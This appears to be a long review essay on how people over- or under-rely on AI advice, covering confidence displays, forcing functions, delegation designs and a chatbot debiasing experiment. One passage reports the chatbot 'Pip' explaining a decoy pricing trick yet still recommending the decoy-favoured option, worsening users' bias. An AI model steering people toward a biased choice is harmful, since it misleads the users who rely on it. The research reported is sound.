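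The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the method of estimating uncertainty changed along with it. The figures for words came from token probabilities, while those for steps and whole answers came from the model's own reports. The displays differed too, and only the diagram divided the answer into arguments for and against a central claim, which gave people something extra to think about. The researchers argue that each level needs its own method in practice, and they removed obvious conflicts between the three versions. The experiment therefore compares three realistic designs. To isolate the effect of detail, they could have shown one group a self-reported figure for each step and another group only the average of those figures.

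### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three other ways to make people more cautious. About 400 people answered two difficult questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers showed them good and bad advice about equally often.

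Some participants saw a disclaimer under the advice, which reminded them to verify it. Others saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, in pink if the word's probability was below about 61% and in red if it was below 37%. A third group got an implicit answer, which made the argument but left out the conclusion. On the law questions, the results for RAIR (accepting a needed correction) and RSR (resisting bad advice) were:

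| Advice | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| With a disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| With highlights | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Implicit answer | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Their version of RSR also counts cases in which both the advice and the person's first answer were wrong. Highlights and implicit answers both made people significantly better at resisting bad advice, but people also seemed to accept good advice less often. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI's advice is good. If it were good in half of all disagreements, people would choose correctly 55% of the time with plain advice and 57% with highlights. If it were good in 80% of disagreements and people's habits stayed the same, the figures would be 62% and 54%, so the highlights would do harm.

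The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved the balance between the two kinds of reliance (p = 0.04). This result may be due to chance, because Bo and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons and the disclaimer brought no such improvement on the jar task. They also warn that people may stop noticing a message that never changes. People can't tell from a fixed disclaimer which answer to doubt, and an overall accuracy figure has the same limitation.

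In the jar task, the implicit answer left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to work out the AI's number themselves, and many didn't. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. Participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. On the law questions, their confidence rose more when they chose wrongly between the AI's answer and their own than when they chose correctly.

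### When people read "confident" as "checked"

A confidence label can also discourage checking because people misunderstand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about such labels. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One said that a very confident chatbot had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

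The same researchers surveyed 1,000 American AI users. About 96% said they checked chatbot answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources. Among the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a medical question.

In one experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, sources with a confidence phrase, or nothing extra. On a five-point scale for accuracy, people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and answers marked as low confidence 3.62, a small difference given that the percentages were 85% and 30%. Once people learned whether the answer was right,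 the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust.

The indicators could not have helped anyone spot errors, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. They also asked about people's impressions and did not measure whether people would follow or check the advice. Trust fell more when a confident answer turned out to be wrong than when an unconfident one did, which suggests a reason for caution.

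### Leading people to the doubtful claim

Mei and colleagues built U-Lens to make a chatbot's answers easier to check. It marks doubtful words, sentences and passages in a long answer, as well as pairs of statements that seem to conflict, and lists them with the most doubtful first. If the reader selects one, a card explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it, for instance by searching for a date or asking the model what a vague term means. A statistical model ranks the items by estimating whether a claim has factual support. The researchers trained it on 7,059 pieces of text that another AI had checked against the web.

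Eighteen people used both U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. With each, they had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only five statements. With U-Lens, they took 22 minutes on average and used 0.13 of their five checks on statements without an error. With the simpler display, they took 29 minutes and used 1.75 checks on such statements.

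They were less successful at judging the statements they had selected. They were right about the statements they checked 73% of the time with U-Lens and 63% with the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. U-Lens therefore helped people find doubtful claims, but it was less clear that it helped them judge whether those claims were true. The researchers had also chosen texts with a fair number of errors. In an answer with almost no errors, even the statements at the top of the list might be mostly true.

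The larger risk is that people miss errors in the unmarked text. Six of the 18 participants worried that following the list had made their reading fragmented or narrow. One said they would never have checked a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked, even if it contained an error. Mei and colleagues did not report how many errors people missed in the whole text, so checking faster may have led people to overlook mistakes.

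Another approach is to put the evidence beside the answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. They could accept each verdict or ask for more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open two documents it had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The system produced the uncertainty explanations by looking for passages in the claim and documents that agreed or conflicted, then having a language model describe how these affected the AI's certainty.

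Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. But they used the documents less when they had an explanation, and returned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. So the people who most need to check the AI's answer may be the most satisfied with an explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that an explanation can be persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

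The setting made checking unusually easy because the documents were short and one click away. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. After a pilot in which people often read the documents and ignored the AI, the researchers also added a time limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. In ordinary use, people with good evidence in front of them might pay even less attention to explanations.

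The clinic can record which claims doctors check with and without the cue to find out whether the cue leads to checking or replaces it. Suppose a chatbot's answer makes ten claims, two of which are wrong. Doctors who see no marks and check four claims at random will find 0.8 errors on average. Now suppose the screen marks three claims and the doctors check only those. If the marked claims include one of the errors, the doctors find more with less work. If the marks are no better than chance, they find only 0.6 errors on average. If an explanation next to each mark satisfies them so well that they check nothing, they find no errors.

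The clinic could also have the software pick one unmarked claim at random from each answer for the doctor to check. If 10 of 200 checks find an error, about 5% of unmarked claims are wrong. If the errors are unrelated, about 30% of answers with seven unmarked claims would then contain at least one unmarked error, so doctors would have good reason to check more than the marked claims.

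## When to show the AI's advice and how much of it

The clinic must also decide when to show the AI's score. It could show the score with the scan, after the doctor has entered her own diagnosis, when she presses a button, or after a half-minute delay.

Order can matter even when people end up with the same information. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four Amazon products three times: after reading the product description, after reading either customer reviews or an AI summary of reviews, and after reading the other. Some summaries contradicted the reviews. The summary swayed people more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews more helpful, even though the summary sometimes moved their judgement more. The clinic therefore can't find out by asking its doctors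 how much an early score sways them.

### Making people think before they follow

In medicine, checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors before they settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to identify that ingredient and suggested replacing one with less carbohydrate.

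Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the image. The results for picking the right ingredient to replace were:

| | Suggestion at once | Click, own choice first or wait | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
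| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right on all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the figures imply that people's accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, apparently because they rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

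People found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust the designs that protected them least from the AI's mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that too much interruption can harm performance.

Buçinca and colleagues worried that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement in 2% of cases without forcing and 11% with it. Other people improved only from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, so the gap between them may depend on how hard the task is.

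### Giving people more time

A delay can also come after the advice. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) explains anchoring on an AI's answer as people starting from that answer and adjusting too little, because thinking takes time. In its first experiment, 47 people saw an AI's predictions while judging whether students would pass a course. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had changed a right prediction to a wrong one. Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds per case and could not move on sooner. They rejected 48% of the altered predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions, however long they had. Extra time therefore seems to have helped them reject predictions they could tell were wrong, without making them more sceptical in general.

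The second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. One group had 25 seconds for each case when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. On the low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, this group was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when the screen also showed whether the AI's confidence was high or low. But people who never saw the AI's predictions were right on 61.8% of these cases, so the best design recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost by showing the predictions. Over all cases, every group, including the people without AI, was right 61% to 62% of the time.

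No group saw the confidence labels without the change in timing, so the labels alone may have caused the whole effect. That matters to a busy clinic because labels take no time, while a 30-second delay on every scan adds more than eight hours per thousand women.

### Committing to a first answer

Having a doctor enter her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's prevents her from anchoring on the AI's, though she may then anchor on her own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then showed them the AI's answer, and then an explanation of that answer. Participants could change their own answer after seeing each.

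| Step | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. The participants solving puzzles also made little use of the AI's answers, although they saw on screen that it had been right about 76% of the time. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, their odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower. Sticking with their first answers was a poor strategy, because nearly two-thirds of those answers were wrong. In the exercise experiment, contrastive explanations given after a first answer did not reduce over-reliance.

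In a second study by Cohen and colleagues, 100 other people solved similar puzzles, and those with AI saw its answer from the start. They were right 54% to 61% of the time, depending on what else the screen showed, compared with 25% for people without AI. People with AI roughly matched the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Comparing the two studies suggests that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's makes people less accurate, but the evidence is weak because the studies used different puzzles and AIs of different accuracy.

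Explanations did help in a third study, where 80 people answered law-school admission questions. Those who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. A reader can check a verbal argument against the question, but a description of a visual pattern may be harder to check. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

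Experts can also stick to a wrong first answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two AIs. When one AI repeated the team's mistake, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, though keeping the mistake was not obviously unreasonable, since two of the three answers agreed on it. When people and AI disagreed, the AIs' stated confidence was close to useless for telling who was right. The teams still did better than either people or AI alone. Even when neither side was right at first, they reached the right answer 5.5% of the time.

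### Advice on request

A button for requesting advice saves time when the doctor doesn't need help. But an overconfident doctor may never use it, and a tired one may be tempted to use it every time. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week chess course with over 200 students. All received automatic tips at key moments, and half could also request help whenever they wanted. The students without that option improved by 64%, while those who had it improved by 30%. This second group went from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last, although they knew they were relying on the AI too much.

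The students with the button played better during training, so the harm appeared only when they played without it. That is a strong reason for a clinic training junior doctors to leave the button out. A senior doctor who will always have the AI mainly needs to ask for its advice in the right cases, and the course did not test that skill.

People can learn when to use an AI if they quickly see its results. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, a team could also mute an AI that was allowed to answer some questions by itself. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and the researchers estimate that these teams captured 79% of the possible gain. But 73% of their muting decisions came later than would have been best, when the AI may already have lost them points. Doctors would probably react much later, because it can take months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

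### Flagging a decision or recommending one

An AI can prompt people to think without giving them an answer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players, including 36 titled masters. At critical moments, an AI recommended the best move in some games and only marked the decision as critical in others. The players also completed some games without help.

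Both signals improved play. Recommendations improved the immediate move more, but afterwards players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Warnings also led to stronger play in later moves. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from a warning, while weaker players gained less from warnings. This is plausible, because a warning helps only players who can find a good move themselves once they know it exists.

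The researchers think that the recommendations interrupted players' thinking and made them put in less effort. Another possible reason is that the best move led to positions the players did not understand. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) points out that a chess engine's best move assumes perfect play afterwards. It proposes recommending the move that gives the player the best chance from there on, given their strength, and tests this on simulated human play. If players are thinking less, the AI should say less, but if they can't follow up on the best move, it should recommend a simpler plan. Giving the same later positions to players who had not received the recommendation would help show which explanation is right.

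A doctor choosing a series of treatments faces a similar problem, since the first choice affects all the later ones. For a single scan, the immediate decision matters more. A clinic's AI would also raise many false alarms, whereas the chess AI identified critical moments almost perfectly.

Bad advice can still do harm when the AI says less. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI that only named treatment plans to avoid had little effect overall. But when it wrongly advised against good plans, the share of participants choosing those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

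### Comparing the person with the AI

All of these designs assume that a person should make every decision. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) instead ask which cases the AI should decide by itself, and how much of its prediction people should see in the rest. Testing every possible design would take too many experiments, so they measure one curve and calculate the best design from it.

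Suppose a calibrated AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true. V(*x*) is the chance that a person who sees this probability correctly judges the statement true or false. Someone who simply follows the AI answers "true" if *x* is above 50% and "false" if it is below, and is right with a probability of:

max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

For example, if the AI puts the probability at 24%, someone who follows it answers "false" and has a 76% chance of being right. People who reasoned perfectly would never do worse than this, since they could always copy the AI. If V(*x*) is lower, people are overriding the AI too often, and it would be more accurate to let the AI decide. Agarwal and colleagues estimated these values for people checking facts with GPT-4o:

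| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the probability, V(*x*) | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | People |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | People |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The two accuracies were equal when the AI's probability was about 33% or 69%, so the best policy was to let the AI decide below 33% or above 69% and leave the cases in between to people.

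The shape of V shows how much of the AI's prediction people should see. Suppose the AI gives 42 statements a 24% chance of being true and 58 others an 81% chance. If people see these figures, they should judge 73% of the first group and 79% of the second correctly, or about 76 of the 100 statements. If they see only the average of 57% beside every statement, they should get about 64 right. Following the AI would get about 79 right.

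Showing the exact figures works better here than showing the average because V is convex, meaning it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. If V is convex everywhere, people should see the exact probability in every case left to them. The estimated curve for V was close to convex.

The relationship between the probability people see and their accuracy could have another shape if confident predictions made people careless. Suppose people who see a probability of 60% are right 70% of the time. Those who see 75% check carefully and are right 85% of the time, but those who see 90% stop checking and are right only 90% of the time. For an equal mix of 60% and 90% cases, showing the exact figures would give an accuracy of 80%, while showing the average of 75% for every case would give 85%. Something like this may have happened in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters. *Human-AI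 collaboration*, by Collins, reports that recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse AI stayed alert.

The method also assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on its wording or on whether a figure of 57% describes one kind of case or is an average of several. Framing can change decisions, so a clinic that replaces the figures with words would have to measure V again.

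### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could see GPT-4o's calibrated probability and search the web. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they did better than the AI when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident.

In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues had other participants try five designs:

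| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People see one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The three-level signal, which replaced each probability with the average for its range (24%, 57% or 81%), did as well as exact probabilities. The experiment used only numbers, so it doesn't show that labels such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", or traffic-light colours, would work as well.

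Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with showing people its probability every time. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Once the AI had decided these cases, showing its probability for the others added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. V is fairly flat in the uncertain range, so it made little difference whether people saw 40%, 60% or nothing.

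Before the second stage, the researchers used V to predict each design's accuracy, and every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. People without the AI did slightly better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people.

People lost accuracy on confident cases mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1.

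An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found the opposite among radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves. A simple model shows how both errors can produce the same behaviour:

final odds = (AI's odds)^b × (odds from one's own evidence)^c

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, both exponents should be 1. Suppose the AI gives a statement odds of 4 to 1 of being true, and a person's own evidence gives odds of 1 to 3. The correct combined odds are 4 × ⅓ = 1.33, a probability of 57%. The fact-checkers' estimated exponents were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own evidence, which gives 34%. The radiologists' were 0.26 and 0.87, which gives 36%. Both groups would wrongly override the AI, the fact-checkers mainly because they gave their own evidence too much weight and the radiologists mainly because they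 gave the AI too little.

Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the radiology study's conclusion that, unless doctors' errors can be corrected, each case should go either to a person or to the AI, but rarely to a person with the AI's help. The fact-checking experiment is consistent with this. Even a statistical model that combined people's own probabilities with the AI's was right only 75.3% of the time, so there was little to gain from combining them better. The gain could be larger if the AI knew things that people didn't. Kong and colleagues suggested training AI with that aim, as did Moehring in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

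### With a mid-2026 model

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. For the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced its probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and used the old V to predict the results for 5,000 of the statements:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
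| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people in the third design | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, giving people the final say on every statement was slightly better than leaving them out, but with the newer model it would lower accuracy by more than three percentage points. Under the best design, people would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but this would add almost nothing to accuracy because the AI would do about as well as they do on most of those statements.

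These predictions assume that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o, but people who know that AI has improved may override it less often. The new model is also probably more accurate than the table suggests, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

### The case for keeping people in the decision

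There are reasons besides accuracy to have a doctor read a scan. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that a human expert can be held legally and ethically accountable, and that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. Doctors who stop reading scans may also lose the skill to notice when the AI fails. But a doctor who approves whatever the AI recommends provides little oversight and may lose that skill anyway.

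Berger and colleagues therefore propose keeping the doctor and dropping the advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Suppose each doctor is right on 85% of scans, the AI is right on 90%, each scan has two possible answers, and all errors are unrelated. The chance of a right final answer is then:

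0.85 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 95%

The three terms cover the cases in which the doctor and AI are both right, only the doctor is right at first, and only the AI is right. The second doctor would have to read 22% of the scans.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice, using over 41,000 recorded decisions from ten sets of data, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. The procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 points overall. When people disagreed with the AI, they behaved differently from an independent second person:

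| | Person who receives the AI's advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer when the AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| Gives the right answer when the AI is wrong | 80% | 47% |

The second person does better overall if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In these data, the AI was right in about 62% of them. The 47% in the table also shows that a second person often made the same mistake as the AI, so their errors were related. A real clinic should therefore expect less than the 95% in the example.

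Some of the gain comes from asking another person, which was necessary in 22% to 49% of cases. The researchers also calculated the results from answers people had given separately, so they did not test how a second doctor behaves when she knows her colleague and the AI disagree. The procedure did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance.

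A clinic that considers letting the AI decide confident cases also has to weigh the harm from each kind of error. Of the 893 women in a thousand with a low score, 2 have cancer. If the AI clears them all, it is right 99.8% of the time. Suppose a doctor who reads these scans would find one of the two cancers and recall 1% of the healthy women, about 9. She would be right 98.9% of the time, so the AI is more accurate. But if a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, finding that one cancer outweighs the 9 false alarms. It would not outweigh the roughly 45 false alarms she would cause if she recalled 5% of the healthy women.

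Agarwal and colleagues' method can handle this if V measures harm instead of accuracy. The clinic would need to know how many cancers its doctors find among low-scoring scans and how many healthy women they recall, and it can't learn this from scans that no doctor reads. Even if the clinic lets the AI clear most low-scoring scans, it should keep sending a random sample of them to doctors who don't know the score.

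## Which intervention suits which error

Most experiments test one intervention on one kind of error, so they offer little help to a clinic choosing between interventions. In August 2025, however, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, used a single design to test an AI chatbot as an intervention against several errors.

### One chatbot, four errors

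BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports the answers of 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, split into four groups. The first group had no AI. The second could click to ask "Pip", a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third had to send Pip at least one message before answering, with a request for help already typed in. The fourth also had to send a message, but their version of Pip asked questions to make them reflect and gave no answers.

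In each problem, half the participants saw a version with one detail changed. To test outcome bias, BIT asked people to imagine driving a taxi to the airport by the better of two routes, where drivers are late 11% of the time, compared with 15% on the other. In one version the passenger caught the flight, and in the other the passenger missed it. Participants then chose a route for the next trip. Another problem tested the sunk cost effect, the tendency to stick with something because of money already spent. A club had paid a non-refundable $30 or $300 for a hotel room when the library offered a better room for free.

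In the anchoring problem, participants said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a random figure, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the actual number. The last problem concerned the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. All participants could choose an online magazine subscription for $59 or a print and online subscription for $125. Half also saw the decoy, a print-only subscription for $125.

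The size of each error is the difference between the answers to the two versions. For the decoy effect, it is the drop in the share choosing the cheap subscription. Some of these figures follow from BIT's regression estimates:

| Error | No AI | Optional AI | Required AI | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias (percentage points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Sunk cost effect (percentage points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
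| Anchoring (shift in median estimate) | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy effect (percentage points) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Required help significantly reduced three of the errors but tripled the fourth. Optional help significantly reduced only anchoring and significantly increased the decoy effect, but people in that group may never have clicked to see the help.

### A cure or just the answer?

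The anchoring result is poor evidence that Pip reduces anchoring, even though it looks the most impressive of the results. The true figure is about 9,900 births a day, and BIT's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) acknowledges that people who had to use Pip will have seen it in the chat. The regression estimates put their median answers at about 8,800 after the low number and 9,700 after the high one, compared with about 600 and 24,000 without AI. Someone who copies a correct number shows no anchoring, even if they would anchor heavily on a question the AI can't look up. People with the reflective version, who did not get the figure, anchored almost as much as the control group.

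Copying could also explain much of the improvement on sunk costs, since Pip recommended the library. If 45% of participants had followed that advice and the rest had chosen as before, the gap would have fallen from 29 to 16 points even if nobody had learned to ignore money already spent.

Another weakness of the sunk cost problem is that its two versions differ in future costs. People who had paid $30 would save the remaining $270 by switching from the hotel to the library, while those who had paid $300 would save nothing. The library was the better room in both versions, but someone who slightly preferred the hotel had a better reason to give it up in the $30 version. Part of the 29-point gap may therefore be a sensible response to the difference in future costs.

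The result for outcome bias is more convincing, because the advice also improved people's choices. Without AI, about 65% chose the worse route after a missed flight and 33% after a smooth trip. With required help, these figures were about 31% and 20%. (BIT's regression table labels the two outcomes the other way round, which contradicts its own description of the result.)

The decoy effect grew because Pip gave different advice in the two versions. When BIT tested Pip without the decoy, the chatbot sometimes called the $125 subscription a price anchor and steered people to the $59 one. With the decoy, it could explain the trick correctly and then still recommend print and online together as "the most logical choice". That option is better than print alone at the same price, but this is no reason to prefer it to the $59 subscription. The share choosing the $59 subscription rose from 78% to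 85% without the decoy and fell from 68% to 55% with it.

An AI may thus share the error it is supposed to correct. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that advanced models often answer questions about facts and probabilities rationally, but that answers about preferences become more human-like as models improve. This fits the contrast between births and magazines. They also found that telling models to decide rationally reduces their biases. Using a model that reasons longer may not help. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that the reasoning version was never the less biased one in its comparison, and recommends checking every model for each bias separately. A clinic could do this by giving its AI both versions of a problem before any doctor sees the advice.

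### The reflective version and the later problems

The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of the four errors. The sunk cost gap was slightly smaller among its users than in the control group, but only because more of them chose the worse room in the $30 version, about 30% compared with 23%. After the low anchor, their median estimate of births was about 300, further from the truth than the control group's 600.

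The reflective version did change answers to a pair of moral dilemmas. Without AI, about 85% of people approved of diverting a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of five, and 14% approved of pushing a man in front of the train to save five. With the reflective version, approval of pushing the man rose to about 27%, while approval of diverting the train hardly changed. BIT suggests that reflection made people more consistent. It is unclear whether that is an improvement, because many people see a moral difference between the two acts.

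BIT then removed the AI and gave everyone a new decoy problem about gym classes and a new sunk cost problem about a cinema ticket. It found no significant differences between the groups. By Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test, the chatbot was a nudge rather than a boost. But the cinema problem was a poor test of learning. People either held a non-refundable ticket or would have had to buy one, so even someone who ignored sunk costs would have been more willing to go if they already had a ticket. The gym result is mildly reassuring, since it gives no sign that people kept making the error the AI had encouraged. BIT did not retest anchoring or outcome bias.

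### How far to trust the experiment

BIT's summary describes the group with required help as "shown AI advice by default", but according to the methods section, people had to send a message before they could answer. BIT therefore tested forced consultation, and a screen that only displays advice may have less effect because people can skip it. The extra time can't explain the benefit, because the reflective group also had to wait for the chatbot and took just as long, with a median of nearly ten minutes.

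Many people also dropped out. The completion rate was 94% in the control group, 83% with optional help, 70% with required help and 65% with the reflective version. If the people who left were those who dislike taking a chatbot's advice, the results would overstate how effective the advice is. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions some of its results could shrink substantially or reverse.

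The choices were also hypothetical, and BIT treats stated intentions as an upper limit on real behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a real donation with a chatbot, with another person, or not at all. Participants judged the chatbot more rational and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. A donation has no correct answer, though, so the chatbot had less to correct than Pip did in the taxi problem.

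BIT's results support forced consultation for problems where the AI reliably identifies the better option. They are weak evidence for asking people to reflect, and no evidence that people learn to avoid the error on their own.

### The best-supported intervention for each error

Evidence on the other errors comes from separate experiments, many of them without AI. Anchoring has the largest literature. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect of about 0.83 standard deviations, with smaller effects in studies that used a remedy. Because those studies also differed in other ways, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied the conditions deliberately, with 1,968 people. It found that remedies reduced anchoring and mental load increased it, while paying people for accuracy made little difference.

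Its results fit the idea that people adjust too little from an anchor better than they fit Mussweiler's explanation, in which an anchor brings supporting reasons to mind. Asking people for reasons against a number may work simply because it makes them adjust further. Less informative anchors also had less influence, so a good AI's estimate should influence people more than a random number would, and resisting it will more often be a mistake.

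A short version of the remedy is enough in some settings. In *Designing to Debias*, by Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 1,221 British public managers and employees set a deadline for answering citizens' emails and rated an employee's performance. An online prompt to give two reasons why the suggested number was inappropriate reduced anchoring, though the effect depended on the context.

People who overrate themselves need a different remedy. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that bringing people's self-confidence into line with their accuracy reduced under-reliance on AI and improved performance, but did not reduce over-reliance. This correction can backfire with people who underrate themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing*, they were better than accurate self-assessors at keeping their correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong, and correcting their self-assessment may have made their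 reliance worse. Perhaps they learned that they were better than they had thought and concluded that they were better than the AI. Receiving AI advice can also inflate people's confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people planning events who were randomly assigned to receive advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

Requiring people to give their own answer before they see the AI's has had mixed results against over-reliance. It was one of the forcing designs that reduced over-reliance in Buçinca's experiment with meals, but Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that it did so.

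People can also follow an AI about as often as they should, but on the wrong cases. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, advice raised people's accuracy on every skin-cancer case the AI got right and lowered it on every case the AI got wrong. Their final accuracy was 67%, below the AI's 80%. A general warning would have made them reject good advice too, so the table gives this error its own row. Rows marked † are based mainly on studies without AI.

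| Error | Best-supported intervention | How it should work | Strength of evidence | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect † | A finished count, such as "8 of 107" | The count already includes the base rate | Moderate for calculation (24% solve problems with counts, 4% with probabilities), unknown for decisions | People repeat the base rate as their answer or apply it twice |
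| Anchoring † | Two reasons why the number may be wrong | People adjust further | Strong without AI | It also weakens the pull of good numbers |
| Framing effect † | Both wordings together | No single wording sets the tone | Moderate (in Kreiner and Gamliel's study the effect fell from 0.93 to 0.16 standard deviations) | Both wordings can leave out the same important fact |
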